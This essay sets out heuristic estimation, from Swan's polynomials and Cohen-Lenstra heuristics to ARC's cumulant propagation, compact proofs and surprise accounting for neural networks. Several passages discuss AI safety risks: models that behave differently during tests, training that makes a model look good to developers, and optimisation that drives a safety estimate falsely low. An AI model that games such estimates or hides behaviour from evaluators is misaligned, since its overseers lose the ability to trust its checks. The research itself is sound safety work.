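The discriminant depends on the derivative, which is 8G⁷G′ + 3u². On division by 8, the first term disappears, so the only part that depends on the shape of G drops out. For g of degree d, with a constant term of 1, the discriminant then leaves the same remainder as 3^(8d) times an odd square, which is 1. The degree 8d is even, so the number of factors is always even and can never be one. For example, g = u + 1 gives

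u⁸ + u³ + 1 = (u³ + u + 1)(u⁵ + u³ + u² + u + 1).

If g has constant term 0, u³ divides the result. The only remaining choice is g = 1, and u³ + 1 also factors.

Brian Conrad, Keith Conrad and Robert Gross repaired the prediction in 2008 by multiplying it by one more correction factor. To compute it, they leave out results with repeated factors, assign each remaining result +1 if it has an even number of irreducible factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and subtract the average from 1. When even and odd are equally common, the correction factor is 1 and the prediction doesn't change. For Swan's polynomial the average is 1, so the corrected prediction is zero. If the number of irreducible factors is always odd, the average is −1 and the corrected prediction is twice the original.

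Both extremes occur for g³ + u over the three-element field when g has leading coefficient 1. If g has degree 1, the number of irreducible factors is always even, so none of the three results is irreducible. If g has degree 2, the number is always odd. The old heuristic gives each of the nine choices of g a probability of about 1/6, so it predicts 1.5 irreducible results, while the corrected heuristic predicts 3. Exactly three are irreducible: u⁶ + u + 2, u⁶ + u³ + u + 2 and u⁶ + 2u³ + u + 1.

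A count would have exposed this error far sooner than the one in Fermat's cubic, because the expected number of irreducible results grows exponentially with the degree of g. The parity law was in print for more than 40 years before Conrad, Conrad and Gross built it into a general prediction. The law depends on derivatives, and D'Alessandro notes that polynomials have useful derivatives while whole numbers do not. The failure therefore gives no reason to distrust the corresponding heuristic for ordinary primes, but it does show that a system used as a model, as polynomials are for whole numbers, can obey laws that do not hold for the system it models.

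### Random groups and roots of unity

Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra's predictions from the early 1980s also needed a correction for hidden structure. They concern number systems in which factorisation may not be unique. Among numbers of the form a + b√−5, for example, 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5). The class group is a finite group that measures how far unique factorisation fails, and its size is the class number.

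Ellenberg (2026), in *Recent Progress around Cohen-Lenstra Heuristics*, recounts that in early computations for imaginary quadratic fields (number systems built from the square root of a negative number), 3 divided 43 per cent of class numbers and 5 divided 23.5 per cent. Random whole numbers would give about 33 and 20 per cent. Cohen and Lenstra instead modelled the class group, whose size is the class number, as a random group. In their model, the probability that the part of the class group associated with an odd prime is a given group is inversely proportional to that group's number of symmetries. The model predicts 44 per cent for 3 and 24 per cent for 5.

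The same prediction is, in Ellenberg's words, "catastrophically false" for the prime 2. Gauss had already shown that each prime factor of the number under the square root tends to enlarge the 2-part of the class group, so it has no stable distribution. Cohen and Lenstra knew this and left 2 out. In 1987 Frank Gerth proposed that the prediction would hold after removing the part that Gauss's theory explains, and Alexander Smith has now proved this for imaginary quadratic fields. The repaired heuristic became a theorem before the original prediction for odd primes did.

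A less obvious problem arises when the starting number system contains extra roots of unity, which are numbers with some power equal to 1. The ordinary fractions contain only 1 and −1, but adding √−3 brings in the cube roots of 1. *Non-abelian Cohen–Lenstra Heuristics in the presence of roots of unity* (2022) reports that for quadratic extensions of this larger system, which add one more square root, the standard heuristic gives a probability of 0.840 that the class group has no part associated with 3. Computations Gunter Malle published in 2008 suggest 0.852 instead.

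A random sample of about 8,500 extensions would separate these two figures by three standard errors. But no amount of data on ordinary quadratic fields would have revealed the difference, because their starting system lacks the cube roots. Ellenberg notes that Gerth had made a related observation in 1989, but Malle's computations clearly showed the discrepancy only about 25 years after the original predictions.

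The polynomial version of the problem helped explain the discrepancy. There, the groups come with a pairing, a rule that combines two elements into a root of unity. If the starting field contains the relevant roots, the pairing matches the group with itself, and in the simplest model the group must then have an even number of independent generators. A group drawn at random without a pairing can have an odd number. The constraint is looser for ordinary number systems, which is consistent with the small size of the discrepancy.

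Mathematicians had to include the pairing in the random object to correct the model. *Random matrices, the Cohen-Lenstra heuristics, and roots of unity* (2014) studies random matrices for the polynomial case. In *Cohen-Lenstra heuristics and bilinear pairings in the presence of roots of unity* (2020), Lipnowski, Sawin and Tsimerman added further invariants of the class group and derived a prediction for number systems that agrees with some numerical experiments. Will Sawin and Melanie Matchett Wood extended the correction in 2023 to any starting number system. Ellenberg finds their version convincing, largely because theorems in the polynomial case support it, but a general proof for number systems still seems far off.

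## Wide random networks: estimates that beat sampling

The circle packings and Swan's polynomials obeyed exact laws that the random model left out. An untrained neural network is unlikely to obey such a law, because a random number generator chose each of its weights independently. The random model therefore describes how the network was actually produced. If heuristic arguments can estimate the behaviour of any neural networks, they should be able to estimate the behaviour of untrained ones.

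Wu and colleagues studied the multilayer perceptron (MLP), one of the simplest kinds of network. It takes in a list of n numbers and passes it through several layers. Each layer multiplies the list by an n × n table of weights and then applies a fixed function, the activation function, to each result. Each position in the list is a neuron, and n is the width of the network. The default activation function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. The weights come from a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, with mean 0 and variance 2/n. The task is to estimate the average output of one particular network, given its weights, when the inputs are independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 1.

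Sampling has a squared error of about 1/N after N runs. Reaching a squared error of ε² therefore takes about 1/ε² runs. Each run takes about n² multiplications per layer, so the total is of order n²/ε² multiplications for a fixed number of layers.

### Two neurons by hand

Wu and colleagues replace the runs with cumulants. The first-order cumulants of a set of quantities are their means, and the second-order ones are their variances and covariances. The third-order cumulant of X, Y and Z is the part of the average of XYZ that the means and covariances do not account for, and higher orders continue in the same way. Cumulants of third order and above are all 0 for a Gaussian distribution, so these cumulants measure how far a distribution is from Gaussian.

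Suppose a network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and its first layer of weights computes z₁ = x₁ and z₂ = 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂. Both results have mean 0 and variance 1, since 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, and their covariance is 0.6. All of this is exact. ReLU then turns z₁ and z₂ into a₁ and a₂, with the following cumulants:

- Each has mean 1/√(2π), or about 0.399.
- Each has an average square of 1/2, because ReLU removes half of a symmetric distribution. The variance is therefore 0.5 − 0.399² = 0.341.
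- Their covariance is the sum of a series. Its first term multiplies the old covariance by the average slope of ReLU at each neuron. The slope is 0 half the time and 1 half the time, so this term is 0.6 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.15. The true covariance is 0.180, and the second term of the series supplies most of the difference.

Now suppose a neuron in the next layer computes a₁ − a₂ and applies ReLU again. The difference has mean 0 and an estimated variance of 0.341 + 0.341 − 2 × 0.15 = 0.382. If we treat it as Gaussian, its average after ReLU is √0.382 × 0.399, or about 0.25. Ignoring the covariance would have given 0.33, and the true average is 0.18.

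Using the exact covariance would improve the estimate only to 0.23. Most of the remaining error arises because a₁ − a₂ is far from Gaussian. It is exactly 0 whenever z₁ and z₂ are both negative, which happens 35 per cent of the time. In a network of width 256, each neuron adds up 256 small contributions, and by the central limit theorem their sum is usually close to Gaussian. The method therefore works better in wide networks.

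### Cumulant propagation

Christiano and colleagues introduced the general method, cumulant propagation, in 2022. The user chooses a maximum order K. The algorithm starts with the cumulants of the inputs, calculates how each table of weights and each activation function changes them, and outputs the estimated mean of the network's output. The step for the weights is exact for the cumulants it receives. The step for the activation function uses a series like the one above, cut off after a few terms, and treats the cumulants it doesn't track as 0.

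Setting these higher-order terms to 0 generalizes the presumption of independence, which amounts to setting a covariance to 0. With K = 2, the algorithm keeps the covariances but leaves out any dependence among three neurons that does not appear in their pairs, which can make its estimates wrong. For example, if x and y are independent fair coin tosses with values +1 and −1, and z is their product, then every pair of the three is independent but xyz is always 1. A calculation that stops at second order would put the average of xyz at 0.

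Applying this default everywhere does not work even in random networks. The covariance of two different neurons is typically about 1/√n, so the later terms of the series, which contain its square and higher powers, are very small when n is large. But a neuron's variance does not shrink with n. In the two-neuron example, the first term alone would give a variance of 1/4 instead of 0.341. The estimate would be too low for every neuron, so the errors would not cancel in a wider network.

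Wu and colleagues therefore separately handle products that contain the same neuron more than once. With K = 2, for instance, they calculate each variance exactly for a Gaussian input. When K is odd, they also keep one summary number from the next order up, which for K = 1 is the average variance. When they removed both adjustments, the squared error stopped falling with width, and the method could no longer compete with sampling.

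Exact variances also prevent one of the failures that Christiano and colleagues found, in which a cumulant-based estimator set an unknown covariance to 0 and then gave the average of a square, which can't be negative, as −1.2. With K = 2, the newer algorithm tracks the covariance of every pair, and its table of covariances is always one that real quantities could have. Scaling a valid table by the average slopes keeps it valid, and so does using the exact variances, because they can only increase the diagonal entries.

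At higher orders, estimates can again be impossible. Suppose a neuron has mean 0 and variance 1, and we want the probability that it exceeds 3. A Gaussian approximation gives 0.00135, and the correction for the third cumulant adds 0.0059 times that cumulant. If the distribution is skewed to the left, with a third cumulant of −0.3, the estimated probability is −0.0004. This is again a negative estimate for the average of a square, because a probability is the average of a quantity that is always 0 or 1 and therefore equals its own square.

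A negative probability is obviously wrong, but the same formula can also give a wrong estimate that looks reasonable. With a third cumulant of −0.2, it gives 0.00017. The true probability for a reversed gamma distribution with that cumulant is 0.00043, so the estimate would be too low by a factor of 2.5.

### The theorem and its conditions

Tracking cumulants up to order K leaves an average squared error of order 1/n^K, and the number of calculation steps grows as n^(K+1). For K of 3 or more, Wu and colleagues found a compressed way to store the largest table of cumulants that reduces the number of steps by a factor of n without changing the answer.

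| K | Squared error | Cost of basic version | Cost of compressed version | Cost of sampling to the same error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/n | n² | | n³ |
| 2 | 1/n² | n³ | | n⁴ |
| 3 | 1/n³ | n⁴ | n³ | n⁵ |
| 4 | 1/n⁴ | n⁵ | n⁴ | n⁶ |

These orders of growth omit constant factors. If the desired error falls between two rows, the user must choose the larger K, which can take up to a factor of n more computation than necessary. The theorem therefore guarantees only that the basic version matches sampling, with computation of order n²/ε². For a squared error ε² of order 1/n² or smaller, it guarantees that the compressed version needs computation of order at most n/ε², a factor of n less than sampling.

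The theorem has several conditions:

- The weights are independent Gaussian numbers, and the error is an average over all such networks. The estimate may be poor for a few of them.
- The number of layers stays fixed while the width grows.
- The activation functions are polynomials. ReLU is not one, although Wu and colleagues believe that more work would extend the proof to it.
- The target error may shrink no faster than some fixed power of 1/n.

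Cramér's theorem about prime gaps also held for almost every random set, but nobody knew whether the primes were typical of such sets. An untrained network is drawn at random, so the paper's theorem does apply to it, at least on average. The Alignment Research Center's summary of the paper, *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, points out that the theorem still gives no guarantee at any particular width.

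### Tests against billions of samples

Wu and colleagues therefore tested the algorithm on networks with 2 to 12 hidden layers and widths from 4 to 256. To find the true averages, they ran each network on about 17 billion (2³⁴) random inputs. They compared errors at equal numbers of arithmetic operations, averaging the errors over five sets of random weights.

At width 256, the squared error of the compressed versions was about 1,000 times lower than that of sampling for networks with 2 hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times lower for networks with 4. With 8 hidden layers, the compressed versions became worse than sampling once K reached 4. Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spaces the test inputs more evenly, improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of 1 to 10. Results with GELU and tanh activation functions were similar to those with ReLU.

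Counting operations somewhat favours the new method, because Wu and colleagues subtracted redundant calculations that their code still performs. These calculations are redundant because the method's tables of cumulants are symmetric. Measured by running time, the method still beat sampling in networks with 2 hidden layers but often did worse in deeper ones. Wu and colleagues expect better code to close most of this gap.

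Increasing K, which adds higher-order cumulants, could make the estimate worse in narrow networks, especially deep ones. Some of these estimates had more than ten times the squared error of a single random run. The higher terms help only when the network is wide enough for its depth, so someone who raises K until the answer stops changing could be misled.

Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error is at most of order (L/n)^K for L hidden layers, and their measurements roughly follow this pattern when L is large. Sampling error does not grow with depth in this way. It is still an open problem whether any mechanistic estimate can match sampling as the number of layers grows without limit.

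### Rare events

To test rare events, Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a threshold that outputs 1 when its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability of crossing the threshold. They used K = 3 on networks of width 256 with three ReLU layers before the threshold. A similar number of operations allowed 5,695 sampling runs, so sampling was of little use for probabilities much below 1 in 5,700.

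At probabilities 100 times below the limit of sampling, or about 1 in 570,000, cumulant propagation had a relative error under 30 per cent. It beat every alternative tested until the probability was nearly 10,000 times below that limit, or about 1 in 57 million. At even lower probabilities, no method did significantly better than guessing 0.

Comparing cumulant propagation with alternatives shows where its accuracy came from. One alternative used samples to estimate the mean and variance of the input to the threshold and assumed the input was Gaussian. Another also estimated the third cumulant from samples and was more accurate, so the distribution's asymmetry matters in the tail. Cumulant propagation was more accurate still because it estimated the third cumulant better than the samples did. When it tracked only means and variances, it did about as well as the Gaussian alternative.

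This is the clearest evidence so far that a heuristic estimate can be accurate for failures that a similar testing budget would miss. But the 30 per cent figure is an average over networks with similar probabilities, so an individual estimate may be further off. Checking the estimates also required far more samples than a similar testing budget would allow. An event with a probability of 1 in 57 million should appear about 300 times in 17 billion runs, but one with a probability of 1 in a trillion would probably not appear at all, leaving only the heuristic argument to support the estimate.

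### A contest on deeper networks

The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* invited others to improve on the method in a public 2026 contest. It concedes that the published algorithms "break down as the depth grows". Contestants could use any method, including sampling, but the organisers strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely. AIcrowd, which co-ran the contest, scored entries mainly by squared error within a fixed budget of operations.

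In the first prize round, which used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, sampling did better than the organisers had expected. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods tended to be variations of sampling. For the second round, the organisers made the networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep to make cumulant methods more competitive. This lowered the ratio of depth to width, L/n, from 1/8 to 1/64, the same as in the four-layer networks on which Wu and colleagues had beaten sampling.

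During the first round, one team developed a version of the cumulant method that had 77 per cent less squared error at the last layer than the published method with K = 3, according to *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, a survey of the entries by the participant jamesrahenry (2026). The team's version still had nearly eight times the error of a sampling method that spread its inputs very evenly.

Combining the two approaches can also improve estimates. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) describes a second-round entry that gave covariance propagation a weight of three quarters and sampling a weight of one quarter. It did better than either method alone because their errors differ and partly cancel. But for a model that might behave differently during tests, including sampling would bring back the assumption that unseen behaviour resembles seen behaviour.

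### The matching sampling principle

The Alignment Research Center believes that the success with random networks is part of a general pattern. Its matching sampling principle, from 2025, is a conjecture that a mechanistic estimate can always do at least as well as sampling if it has the right explanation of the system. In more detail, for every type of network there should be one estimator, and for every setting of the weights there should be an explanation no longer than a constant times the number of weights. With that explanation, for any ε, the estimator should satisfy three conditions:

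- It takes no more time than about 1/ε² runs of the network.
- Its squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the output, as with 1/ε² samples.
- It is mechanistic.

An explanation could satisfy the first two conditions just by containing the answer. To prevent this, the principle gives the network a second input that selects a question at random, and the same explanation must work for every question. With enough possible questions, the explanation can't fit all the answers.

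The third condition has no formal definition. The Alignment Research Center describes it as a ban on assuming that unseen behaviour resembles seen behaviour, even for a single component of the network. Its example is to estimate the average of the +1 and −1 values summed in Pólya's conjecture, over the whole numbers up to 2³⁰ (about a billion).

A sampler would evaluate m random numbers and divide their total by m. A mechanistic estimator could presume that the values are balanced and independent, and divide the same total by 2³⁰, which keeps its estimate close to 0 unless m is very large. The true average is within a few hundred-thousandths of 0, so a sampler would need hundreds of millions of evaluations to do as well as a guess of 0. If the values had been unbalanced, the mechanistic estimate could have been very poor. ARC expects that someone could correct it by adding an argument about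 the imbalance to the explanation.

The case for the principle rests on a similar idea. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 on 49 per cent of inputs, although a simple heuristic predicts 50 per cent. A sampler needs about 10,000 runs to detect the difference. If the difference arises because some gates share inputs, an explanation can include that fact. If it arises because only 10 of the 100 bits matter and, by chance, slightly under half of their 1,024 combinations give 1, the explanation can list those 10 bits and the estimator can check the combinations directly. If it has time to check only 512 of them, it can assume that the rest are evenly split, which should still be slightly better than sampling.

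This reasoning makes the principle plausible, but it assumes that every discrepancy has an explanation short enough to use. The solved cases do not test that assumption. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that compete with sampling on several other random problems, such as estimating the fraction of space where a set of random linear inequalities all hold. None of these problems has learned parameters, so none needs an explanation.

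A stronger version of the principle has turned out to be false. The squared error of sampling after N runs is proportional to 1/N, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. ARC conjectured that there is always a mechanistic estimator whose squared errors have a finite sum, which would make it slightly better than sampling. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reports such estimators for several problems, but also reports that after about six months of work an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to the conjecture.

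The researchers confirmed the counterexample with the proof checker Lean. It refutes only a version of the conjecture based on how often an estimator reads the random data, but the version based on computing time is very likely false too. The counterexample doesn't refute the matching sampling principle, because that principle only requires an estimator to do as well as sampling.

ARC wanted the stronger conjecture as a formal substitute for the word "mechanistic". If mechanistic estimators always beat sampling slightly, AI systems could have looked for them by searching for estimators with that advantage. Hilton and colleagues say the counterexample makes them less hopeful about finding a simple formal substitute, but only slightly less confident in the principle itself. Even without the counterexample, beating sampling would not have been enough to identify a mechanistic estimator, since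 quasi-Monte Carlo sampling often beats ordinary sampling too.

### Why training breaks the guarantee

In a random network with a large width n, cumulants typically shrink by a factor of about √n with each additional order. With a thousand neurons per layer, the covariances between different neurons are around 0.03, and the third-order cumulants are around 0.001. The theorem depends on this shrinkage, which makes it safe to drop the high orders.

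Training can create the kind of connection that the calculation drops. In the coin-toss example, all the covariances were 0 and the third-order cumulant was 1. A network that learns to compare several features at once may contain relations like this because they help it do its task. The Alignment Research Center found the problem in networks with a single very wide hidden layer, where the first table of weights was random but the second could take any values. The largest cumulants of such a network need not be the low-order ones, so the researchers did not expect cumulant propagation to work.

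Their alternative approximates the network by a polynomial and supplies the polynomial's coefficients as the explanation. The cumulants of the output are then infinite sums of terms built from those coefficients. When the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, there is enough time to add the terms by brute force. For less extreme widths, the researchers had made only partial progress by the end of 2025.

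An early training experiment also suggests a limit. Wu and colleagues trained networks of width 8 to imitate random networks of width 16, using gradient descent to reduce a cumulant-based estimate of the difference between them. This worked, but slightly less well than ordinary training on samples with similar compute. They suggest that the estimate may get worse as the weights stop being random. Sampling errors also change direction from step to step, so they tend to average out, whereas the errors of a deductive estimate can push the network the same way every time.

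This matters for the plan to train a model until its estimated probability of catastrophe is low. Training could lower the estimate by making the model safer, or by moving it towards weights for which the estimate is too low. The theorem does not limit the second effect, because it averages over random weights and does not cover weights that an optimiser or an adversary has selected.

### Structure and randomness

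Wu and colleagues propose treating trained weights as a random part combined with a structured part that training has selected because it reduces the network's errors. The idea comes from Tao's work on the primes, and Granville's model, which treats small divisors exactly, has the same form. An estimator for a trained network would follow the structured part in detail and presume independence for the rest.

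The difficulty is finding the structured part. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) suggests that the explanation could describe a new probability distribution for which the trained weights look like a typical random draw. This description would in effect compress the weights. An algorithm would start from the random network that the theorem covers and update the description after each training step. ARC compares this to a proof by induction in which the researchers have completed part of the first case and expect the inductive step to be much harder.

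ARC doubts that this proposal works as stated. A network might scramble its own weights with a one-way function, which is easy to compute but very hard to reverse, and then act on the result. A compressed description of the weights could miss the relevant structure, which would be in the scrambled output.

The shortest description is not always useful either. AlphaZero, a system that learned board games by playing against itself, can be described very briefly by the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed. But recovering the weights from that description means repeating the whole training process. The Alignment Research Center researcher who gives this example suggests using a series of descriptions instead, each longer than the last but faster to run. The researcher says good small examples would be a big advance and continued failure to find them would be "a huge red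 flag".

The theorem also assumes Gaussian inputs, but nobody can write down a formula for the requests that people send to a chatbot. ARC would accept sampling here, using real requests to estimate the distribution of inputs and then calculating the model's average behaviour over it. ARC's reasoning is that training may have shaped the model to look good to its developers, whereas nothing has shaped the world's requests to deceive them. This leaves out attackers, who do choose their requests for that purpose, and ARC has spent little time on the problem so far.

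The trained networks that researchers can understand are still far smaller than the random networks they can analyze. Cumulant propagation estimates the average output of a random network with width 256 and 4 hidden layers, which has 327,680 weights, better than sampling does. Hilton (2026) reports in *AlgZoo* that the largest trained model ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. The next largest model on which ARC spent substantial effort has 432 parameters, and ARC did not fully understand it.

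## Small trained networks: heuristic explanations compared with proofs

Some trained networks are small enough for researchers to try both a formal proof and a heuristic argument about them. With funding from ARC, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues proved lower bounds on the accuracy of 151 small transformers, the type of network behind language models (*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2024). Each has 8,320 weights, reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63, and has to output the largest. On average, the networks are right for 99.92 per cent of the 16.8 million possible inputs.

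The networks all solve the task the same way. A transformer's attention mechanism gives each position in the input a share of the attention and mixes the positions' contents in those proportions. These networks give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number that is smaller by one. If the two largest numbers are 40 and 37, for example, 40 gets about 41 times as much attention as 37. The network then copies the mixture to its output, where 40 dominates.

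### Shorter proofs, weaker guarantees

A proof of this kind has two parts. The first is a program that reads a network's weights and returns a number. The second is a mathematical argument that this number can never exceed the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. Nearly all the length comes from running the program, so Gross and colleagues measured length in arithmetic operations. They tried 102 strategies, including these:

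| Strategy | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also assume the worst about some parts separately | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also replace two parts with simple approximations | 2 million | 61.0% |
| Also bound the approximation errors without multiplying out the weights | 2 million | 28.3% |

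The second strategy works because attention produces a weighted average. If the network is right on every simpler input that keeps the same largest and last numbers and repeats one of the others, it must also be right on the original input. This makes the proof about four million times shorter. However, it guarantees only that the failure rate is at most 4.7 per cent, nearly 60 times the actual rate of 0.08 per cent.

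Shorter proofs have to use more knowledge of how the network works, and they give weaker guarantees when that knowledge is only approximately true. Some of them assume that attention depends only on the size of the number being read. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantees were better for networks that fit this assumption more closely.

For this reason, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using compact proofs to grade explanations found by other means. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), researchers have since obtained useful bounds for networks trained on modular addition (clock arithmetic) and on more general group operations, and more detailed explanations again gave better bounds. But people wrote all these proofs by hand, which is the main obstacle to applying the method to larger models.

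### How small errors add up

An explanation of a network always leaves something out. Suppose it leaves out m small effects, each of size e and equally likely to be positive or negative. A proof has to allow for all of them having the same sign, which gives a total error of m × e. If the effects are independent, the products of different effects average to zero, so the average square of the total error is m × e², and the total error is typically about e√m.

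If 10,000 effects each have size 0.001, they total 10 in the worst case, when they all have the same sign. If their signs are random and independent, the total is typically 0.1. If the network scores the correct answer 1 higher than the next-best answer, the proof can't guarantee that the correct answer scores highest, because it must allow for an error of 10. Under the independence assumption, the margin of 1 is ten times the typical error.

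That calculation is sensitive to small correlations between the effects. If every pair of effects has a correlation of 0.01, the typical total rises from 0.1 to about 1, which is as large as the lead. A correlation that small would be hard to notice in any single pair.

Gross and colleagues ran into the worst-case problem when they analysed attention. The attention scores come from multiplying four tables of weights. After removing the main patterns from each table, they were left with four tables that looked like noise, and had to bound how far the product of these could change the difference between two scores. For one network they obtained the following figures:

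| Method | Largest possible change |
|---|---|
| Multiply the tables and look | 1.85 |
| Multiply the tables, then bound the effect from how far the result can stretch a vector | 10.7 |
| Bound each table by how far it can stretch a vector, then multiply the bounds | 43 |
| Bound each table by its overall size, then multiply the bounds | 2,732 |

On the same scale, the score rises by about 7 when a number increases by one. With an allowance of 43, a proof could rely on the network to favour the larger of two numbers only if they differed by at least 7. An allowance of 2,732 is about six times the difference in score between 0 and 63, so the proof is useless. Gross and colleagues found bounds as low as 5.67, but only by multiplying some of the tables together, which lengthens the proof.

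The presumption of independence gives a much better estimate here. The overall size of a table is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and the four tables' sizes multiply to 1,932. If the tables have unrelated orientations, each of the three multiplications reduces the size by a factor of √32, where 32 is the width of the network. The predicted size of the product is therefore about 11, and the actual size is about 12.

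As with the gaps between primes, the same reasoning is less accurate for extremes, here the largest entry, than for the whole. A size of 11 spread over 4,096 entries makes a typical entry about 0.17. If the entries followed a bell curve, the largest would be about 0.6, but it is actually slightly over 1.

Gross and colleagues speculate that there is often no short explanation of why such noise fails to build up, and they suggest using a heuristic estimate of the typical case instead of the worst case. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* makes the same argument with an image classifier in which one neuron detects curves and passes the signal to a later neuron. To prove that the later neuron also detects curves, we would have to rule out a third neuron that cancels the signal. In a heuristic explanation, we assume there is no such neuron until someone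 finds one.

### A heuristic estimate for the same task

Gabriel Wu (2024), in *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, applied this approach to a transformer that finds the largest of ten different numbers. The quantity to estimate was the average probability that the network gives to the correct answer. The calculation has four steps:

- Fix the largest number and the last number in the input, and work out how the attention scores of the other numbers vary.
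- Presume that the scores at different positions are independent, and calculate how much attention the largest number gets.
- Each possible answer's final score is a sum of four terms. Presume that these are independent too, and combine them.
- Convert the final scores into a probability for the correct answer, and average over all cases.

Wu represented each distribution by ten numbers, the averages of its lowest tenth, its next tenth and so on. The calculation took about three seconds and gave 0.99992, compared with a true value of 0.99990. This is an excellent estimate of accuracy, but it puts the probability given to wrong answers at 0.00008 instead of 0.00010, about a fifth too low.

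One close match could be luck, so Wu also tested 100 copies of the network with random noise added to their weights. The estimate rose and fell with the true value but was about 2.5 percentage points too high on average. Using more than ten numbers per distribution consistently lowered the estimate, so the independence assumptions may not cause all of the error.

A sample of 400 random runs would typically miss the true value by at most 2.5 points, so the heuristic estimate was no better on these networks than a very small random sample. ARC points out that the estimate was much closer to the truth than the proofs' lower bounds, although the two projects used inputs of different lengths and measured accuracy differently. Wu's estimate also tended to overstate accuracy, which the proofs could not do, and overstating accuracy is the more dangerous error in a claim about safety.

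### Scoring an explanation by its surprise

An explanation with enough adjustable details can fit anything. ARC therefore scores explanations by surprise accounting, which adds two quantities, with a lower total being better. The first is the surprise of the explanation itself, meaning how many things had to turn out a particular way for it to work. The second is how surprising the behaviour remains once the explanation is known. Both are measured in bits, where an event with probability 1/2ᵇ has b bits of surprise.

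ARC's example is a boolean circuit with eight inputs that outputs 1 for all 256 input combinations. Its top and bottom halves take the same inputs and feed into a final gate.

| What the explanation includes | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is OR, not AND | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
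| Every AND in one half also matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each output is like a coin toss, so 256 outputs of 1 have 256 bits of surprise. An OR gate outputs 1 for three quarters of random inputs, so adding one bit to the explanation to say that the last gate is OR reduces the remaining surprise to 256 × log₂(4/3), or 106.25 bits. The pattern of NOT gates makes the two halves tend to give different outputs, but this raises the chance of a 1 only from 75 to about 78 per cent, so describing the pattern takes almost as many bits as it removes. Together with the pattern of AND and OR gates, however, it means that the bottom half always gives the opposite of the top half. One of them is therefore always 1, which reduces the remaining surprise to zero.

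The total can also be used to decide when to stop looking for an explanation. ARC built the circuit by choosing the top half at random and making the bottom half its exact opposite. This fixed 23 yes-or-no choices, the same as the score, so there is no reason to expect a better explanation. For a trained network, the corresponding figure is how much selection training applied to the weights, which is much harder to measure.

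The score depends on which alternatives were possible. Noticing an OR gate takes one bit if the only alternative was AND, but four bits if the designer could have used any of the 16 two-input gates. ARC has no principled way to choose the set of alternatives, and this has hindered a formal definition.

Surprise accounting partly addresses the problem of overlooked dependences. The 91 bits in the third row indicate that the explanation is missing something. But calculating them requires knowing the circuit's outputs, and nobody has observed the rare failures that matter most for safety.

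ARC proposes finding the best explanation of common behaviour and then working out what it implies about rare behaviour. In the example, the 23-bit explanation would probably also be the best one for a weaker observation, that the circuit outputs 1 at least 99 per cent of the time, and it implies that the circuit always outputs 1. This works if the rare cases follow from the same structure as the common ones. However, the explanation could leave out a separate mechanism that almost never operates, because the omission would add very little surprise to the common behaviour.

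### AlgZoo

ARC has released AlgZoo, a collection of small trained networks on which anyone can test methods of explanation. Hilton describes the collection as containing transformers and recurrent networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, each of which learned one of four kinds of simple task. The recurrent networks read one number at a time and update a small internal state. ARC has spent the most time on recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list.

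| Parameters | Length of list | Accuracy | ARC's estimate from the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | Within about 1 part in 13,000 |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | About as efficient as sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | None that competes with sampling |

The smallest of these networks has two neurons and reads a list of two numbers, so the second-largest number is the smaller one. After studying the network, Hilton's group built a perfect version by hand. Once it has read both numbers, its first neuron contains the second number minus the first, its second neuron contains the first minus the second, and ReLU replaces whichever is negative with 0. For the list 3, 5 the neurons contain 2 and 0. The first neuron is active, so the network correctly chooses the first position.

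The trained version does almost the same thing, but in some cases it gives the two numbers weights that differ by about 1 part in 2,048. It therefore makes mistakes only when the numbers are nearly equal. Simple geometry gives an error rate of about 1 in 2π × 2,048, or 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. Sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to estimate the rate as accurately.

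The explanation has a total surprise of about 40 bits. Of these, 14 come from the signs and sizes of the weights, 4 from comparing the weights the network gives the two numbers in different cases, and 22 from two near-equalities of 11 bits each. Hilton considers this a full understanding because training probably had to select for those near-equalities. But the method checks every case in which the network behaves differently, and the number of cases grows exponentially with the length of the list. For the 32-parameter network, the researchers had to use approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks.

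Hilton's group worked out roughly what five of the 16 neurons in the 432-parameter network do. One holds the largest number before the latest one, and another holds how much the latest number raises the maximum. The other three compare the latest number with a maximum, and two of them leave out an earlier number first. This is useful because leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number. Using this idea, the group built a 22-neuron network by hand that is right 99 per cent of the time, more often than the trained one.

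This still doesn't explain the trained network's accuracy of 95.3 per cent. Most of the other 11 neurons have many connections to one another, and the descriptions of the first five are approximate, with errors that nobody has accounted for. Outside readers have since described more of the network, partly by watching how its neurons respond to test inputs. ARC wants them to deduce those patterns from the weights and use them to estimate the network's accuracy.

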